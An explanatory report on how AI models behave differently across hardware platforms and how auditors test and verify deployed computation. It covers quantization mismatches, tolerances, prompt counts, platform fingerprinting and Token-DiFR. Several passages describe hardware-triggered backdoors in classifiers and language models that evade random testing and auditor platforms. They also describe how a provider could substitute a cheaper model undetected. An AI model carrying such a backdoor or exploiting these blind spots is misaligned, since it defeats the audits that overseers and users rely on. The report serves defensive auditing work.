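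Even a model's weights can differ between platforms when no one has tampered with them. *Quantization* stores weights with fewer digits to save memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that a widely used quantization program produced different files on x86 and Arm processors for three of the four formats tested on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. By default, a compiler may combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. When this compiler option was turned off, the files were identical for all four formats. An auditor who required identical files and didn't know about the option would have rejected a copy that no one had tampered with.

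The second standard tolerates such differences, but it is hard to say how much difference to allow. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B answered yes or no to whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. (It did not.)

| Inference program, attention kernel and GPU | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang, FlashAttention, A100 | 37.75% | 62.24% |
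| SGLang, FlashInfer, H100 | 49.99% | 49.99% |
| TensorRT-LLM, FlashInfer, H100 | 56.22% | 43.78% |

These probabilities correspond to gaps of 0.5, 0 and −0.25 between the logits for "no" and "yes", and a few rounding steps in BF16 could account for all three. A test would need a tolerance of 18 percentage points to accept all three systems, and one of them would still give the wrong answer.

A tight tolerance can still allow large differences in long answers. Suppose that at every position the two platforms' probabilities differ by a total variation distance of at most ε, which means that no set of next tokens is more than ε likelier on one platform than on the other. Then the probability of any given kind of answer, such as a harmful one, differs by at most

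1 − (1 − ε)^L

for answers of L tokens. If ε is 0.001, the limit is about 1 percent for 10 tokens but 63 percent for 1,000. The actual difference may be much smaller, but the tolerance alone doesn't guarantee it.

Comparing probabilities across platforms also does little to catch the classifier backdoors. They rely on an almost exact tie between classes, so the top class can change while the scores agree to several digits. An auditor with both platforms could more easily catch the language-model backdoor this way, because it changes the answers to many prompts and so must change their probabilities.

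The third standard is closest to what users care about. Anthropic applies "strict equivalence standards" to Claude on its three hardware platforms, aiming to give users responses of the same quality on each. Comparing total scores is a weak test of this standard because improvements and declines can cancel out, as they largely did when Xin and colleagues varied a server's traffic. Comparing answers one by one reveals many more of the changes.

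### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose that a fault affects 1 in 1,000 prompts on some platform. A tester sends n independent prompts and recognizes the fault whenever it occurs. The probability of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Prompts | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 4,600 | 99% |

A tester needs about 2,995 prompts (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999) to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. If a tester runs 3,000 prompts and finds no fault, they can be 95 percent confident that the fault rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For n prompts without a fault, that limit is about 3/n.

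The prompts have to be independent and resemble those the model will receive in use. Three thousand variations on thirty questions provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent prompts. The tester also has to recognize the fault. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions one easily spotted symptom of Claude's faults in 2025, Thai and Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. If a check detects only one in five faulty answers, the tester needs about 15,000 prompts.

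A fault that only produces wrong answers is much harder to detect, because the model also makes ordinary mistakes. Suppose the fault lowers accuracy from 80.0 to 79.9 percent, and a tester compares scores from separate random sets of prompts on two platforms. The tester would need about 2.5 million prompts per platform to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 percent significance level. Using the same prompts on both platforms can reduce this number considerably.

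None of this applies to a fault that an attacker has tied to one chosen input. Testing 3,000 prompts limits how often the fault occurs among prompts like the tested ones, and a single chosen prompt adds practically nothing to that rate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, so a random test will almost certainly miss the attacker's choice. Möller and colleagues' altered classifiers did almost as well as the originals on ordinary images, so testing them on such images would have given little reason for suspicion.

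Running more prompts also won't reveal a fault that never occurs on the test chip. Loose and colleagues conclude that once someone has planted such a backdoor, capability and safety results from an auditor's platform do not carry over to the deployment platform.

A developer who divides 3,000 prompts equally among three types of chip has only a 63 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 prompts on just one of those types. Testing every combination of five types of chip, three number formats and four batch sizes would mean testing 60 configurations, which takes 180,000 prompts at 3,000 each.

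The alternative is to send test prompts through the live service, so that each configuration receives roughly its normal share. A 1-in-1,000 fault on chips that handle a tenth of the traffic affects 1 in 10,000 prompts overall, so the tester needs about 30,000 prompts to be likely to catch it. This method is more likely to find faults that affect more users, but it can still miss a serious fault on a rarely used chip.

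The tests also have to continue after deployment. InfoQ (2025) reports that a misconfiguration of Anthropic's TPU servers corrupted some of Claude Opus 4's answers from August 25 to 28 and some of Sonnet 4's until September 2. A test on the right hardware a week earlier would have missed the problem because it had not started yet.

### Recognizing a platform from a model's outputs

Customers and outside evaluators often can't see which hardware a provider uses. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues tried to identify it from rounding patterns in a model's outputs (*Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, 2024). They sent the same requests to a model on several known platforms and trained a classifier to recognize each platform from the digits of the returned logits.

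The method worked well when the researchers knew the model and could run it on every candidate platform. In the hardest of these tests, the classifier chose among 18 combinations of three GPUs, two number formats and three attention kernels, and was right 83.9 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. It recognized all nine BF16 combinations without error but only 64 to 74 percent of samples from each FP16 combination. With SGLang on rented GPUs, a setup closer to a commercial service, accuracy across 16 combinations was 99.1 percent.

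The classifier performed much worse on models it had not seen before. For unseen language models, Zhang and colleagues tested only whether it could identify the number format, not the GPU. Average accuracy ranged from 22.7 to 60.3 percent, while guessing among the four formats would give 25 percent.

The method also depends on the batch size, so an auditor needs separate reference data for each common size. A provider could disguise its hardware by adding noise to the outputs. Some platforms, including the RTX 8000 and RTX 2080 Ti GPUs in the image-classifier tests, gave identical results, so the method can't tell them apart. This is less of a problem for safety, because a backdoor can't distinguish them either.

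At temperature zero, the method in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* identified the inference program, attention kernel and GPU type with 100 percent accuracy from text alone, which is all that many services return. It used as few as 113 prompts. The classifier already had recorded answers from all 30 systems in the test, so the task was mainly to match new answers to those.

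With random sampling, accuracy in identifying the GPU type fell to between 58 and 78 percent, depending on the temperature, compared with 33 percent for guessing among three types. Each of these results used 50 answers per prompt. If the service ran at a different temperature from the reference systems, accuracy was close to guessing. The method also needs a working copy of each candidate system, and outsiders can't build copies of systems run by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it is most useful for checking which hardware runs an openly available model.

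### Checking a provider's computation from a distance

Other methods check whether a provider ran the model it advertised, whatever the hardware. Cryptographic proofs could in principle establish this without anyone repeating the computation, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove each token from a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

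Their own method, Token-DiFR, repeats the computation and measures how far the provider's tokens depart from the expected ones. It relies on a *seed*, a number from which a program generates a fixed sequence of random numbers. For each possible token i, many inference programs add a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, to the logit ℓᵢ, and choose the token with the largest total. A verifier with the same weights and seed can calculate the same totals. If v is the verifier's choice and c is the token the provider returned, the score is

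(ℓ_v + T g_v) − (ℓ_c + T g_c).

Suppose tokens A and B have logits of 10.0 and 9.5 and random numbers of 0.2 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 10.2 and 10.4, so the program should choose B. The score is 0 if the provider returns B and 0.2 if it returns A. An honest provider can get a small score because of rounding, but many large scores suggest that the provider ran something else.

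With honest providers, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with 1 percent false alarms. Storing the model's record of earlier tokens in 8 bits is a subtler change that typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

Hardware differences make the smallest changes harder to find. When the verifier had to accept honest results from both A100 and H200 GPUs, the standard score no longer detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The change was detectable again when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider. One honest inference program deviated about as much as the 8-bit change, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main baseline. A verifier therefore can't rely on statistics alone to decide which differences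 count as acceptable noise.

Token-DiFR needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. It also needs a shared seed unless the temperature is zero. A dishonest provider could run the right model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else.

A provider can instead send a compressed record of the model's internal values. Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights this way, but the record doesn't prove that the provider chose its tokens honestly. *VeriLLM* (2025) also compares internal values and reports that the differences between an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA RTX 5090 were small and easy to distinguish from the effects of quantization. *TAO* (2025) describes a stricter check that requires each operation's result to stay within error limits set for the model.

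Audits that use only text can detect a different model, but they are not designed to detect a change of chip. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method that measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. The method first adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, such as an undisclosed temperature, then counts the answers that are still highly unusual. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one of them the detection rate was zero.

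Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, question models about facts at the edge of their knowledge, where even their mistakes are repeatable. The method detected all 155 substitutions they tried and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. With so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17 percent, by the same calculation as for the 1-in-1,000 fault. The method then flagged 7 of 28 commercial services, and at that rate four or five of those flags could be false alarms.

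*One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study by Gao and colleagues, which found that 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models did not statistically match the original weights. An evaluation of the original weights may therefore not describe what customers of those services receive. A mismatch doesn't establish fraud, because quantization or different settings can also cause one.

### What developers and standards bodies ask for

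Developers have begun to test on the hardware that serves their users, mostly in response to complaints. But Anthropic's planned evaluations on its serving systems and OpenAI's tests of Codex on each type of hardware concerned answer quality. Neither company's report describes repeating a full set of safety tests on every platform.

No public rule appears to require developers to repeat safety tests on each type of hardware that will run a model. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". It asked for comments by March 31, 2026 on a draft guide for voluntary use.

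Researchers generally have to run a model themselves to study how the platform affects it. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares five inference programs on mathematics, science, factual and programming tests. It excludes commercial services because they add components that the provider controls and an experimenter can't hold fixed. An outside evaluator who tests a closed model through such a service has the same problem.

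A provider could solve much of it by recording the chip type, number of chips, software versions, number format and batch size for each evaluation. Cankaya's experiments suggest that these details usually determine the exact bits. An evaluator could then at least see whether the tested configuration matches the one customers use, though for a closed model they would still have to trust the provider's record.
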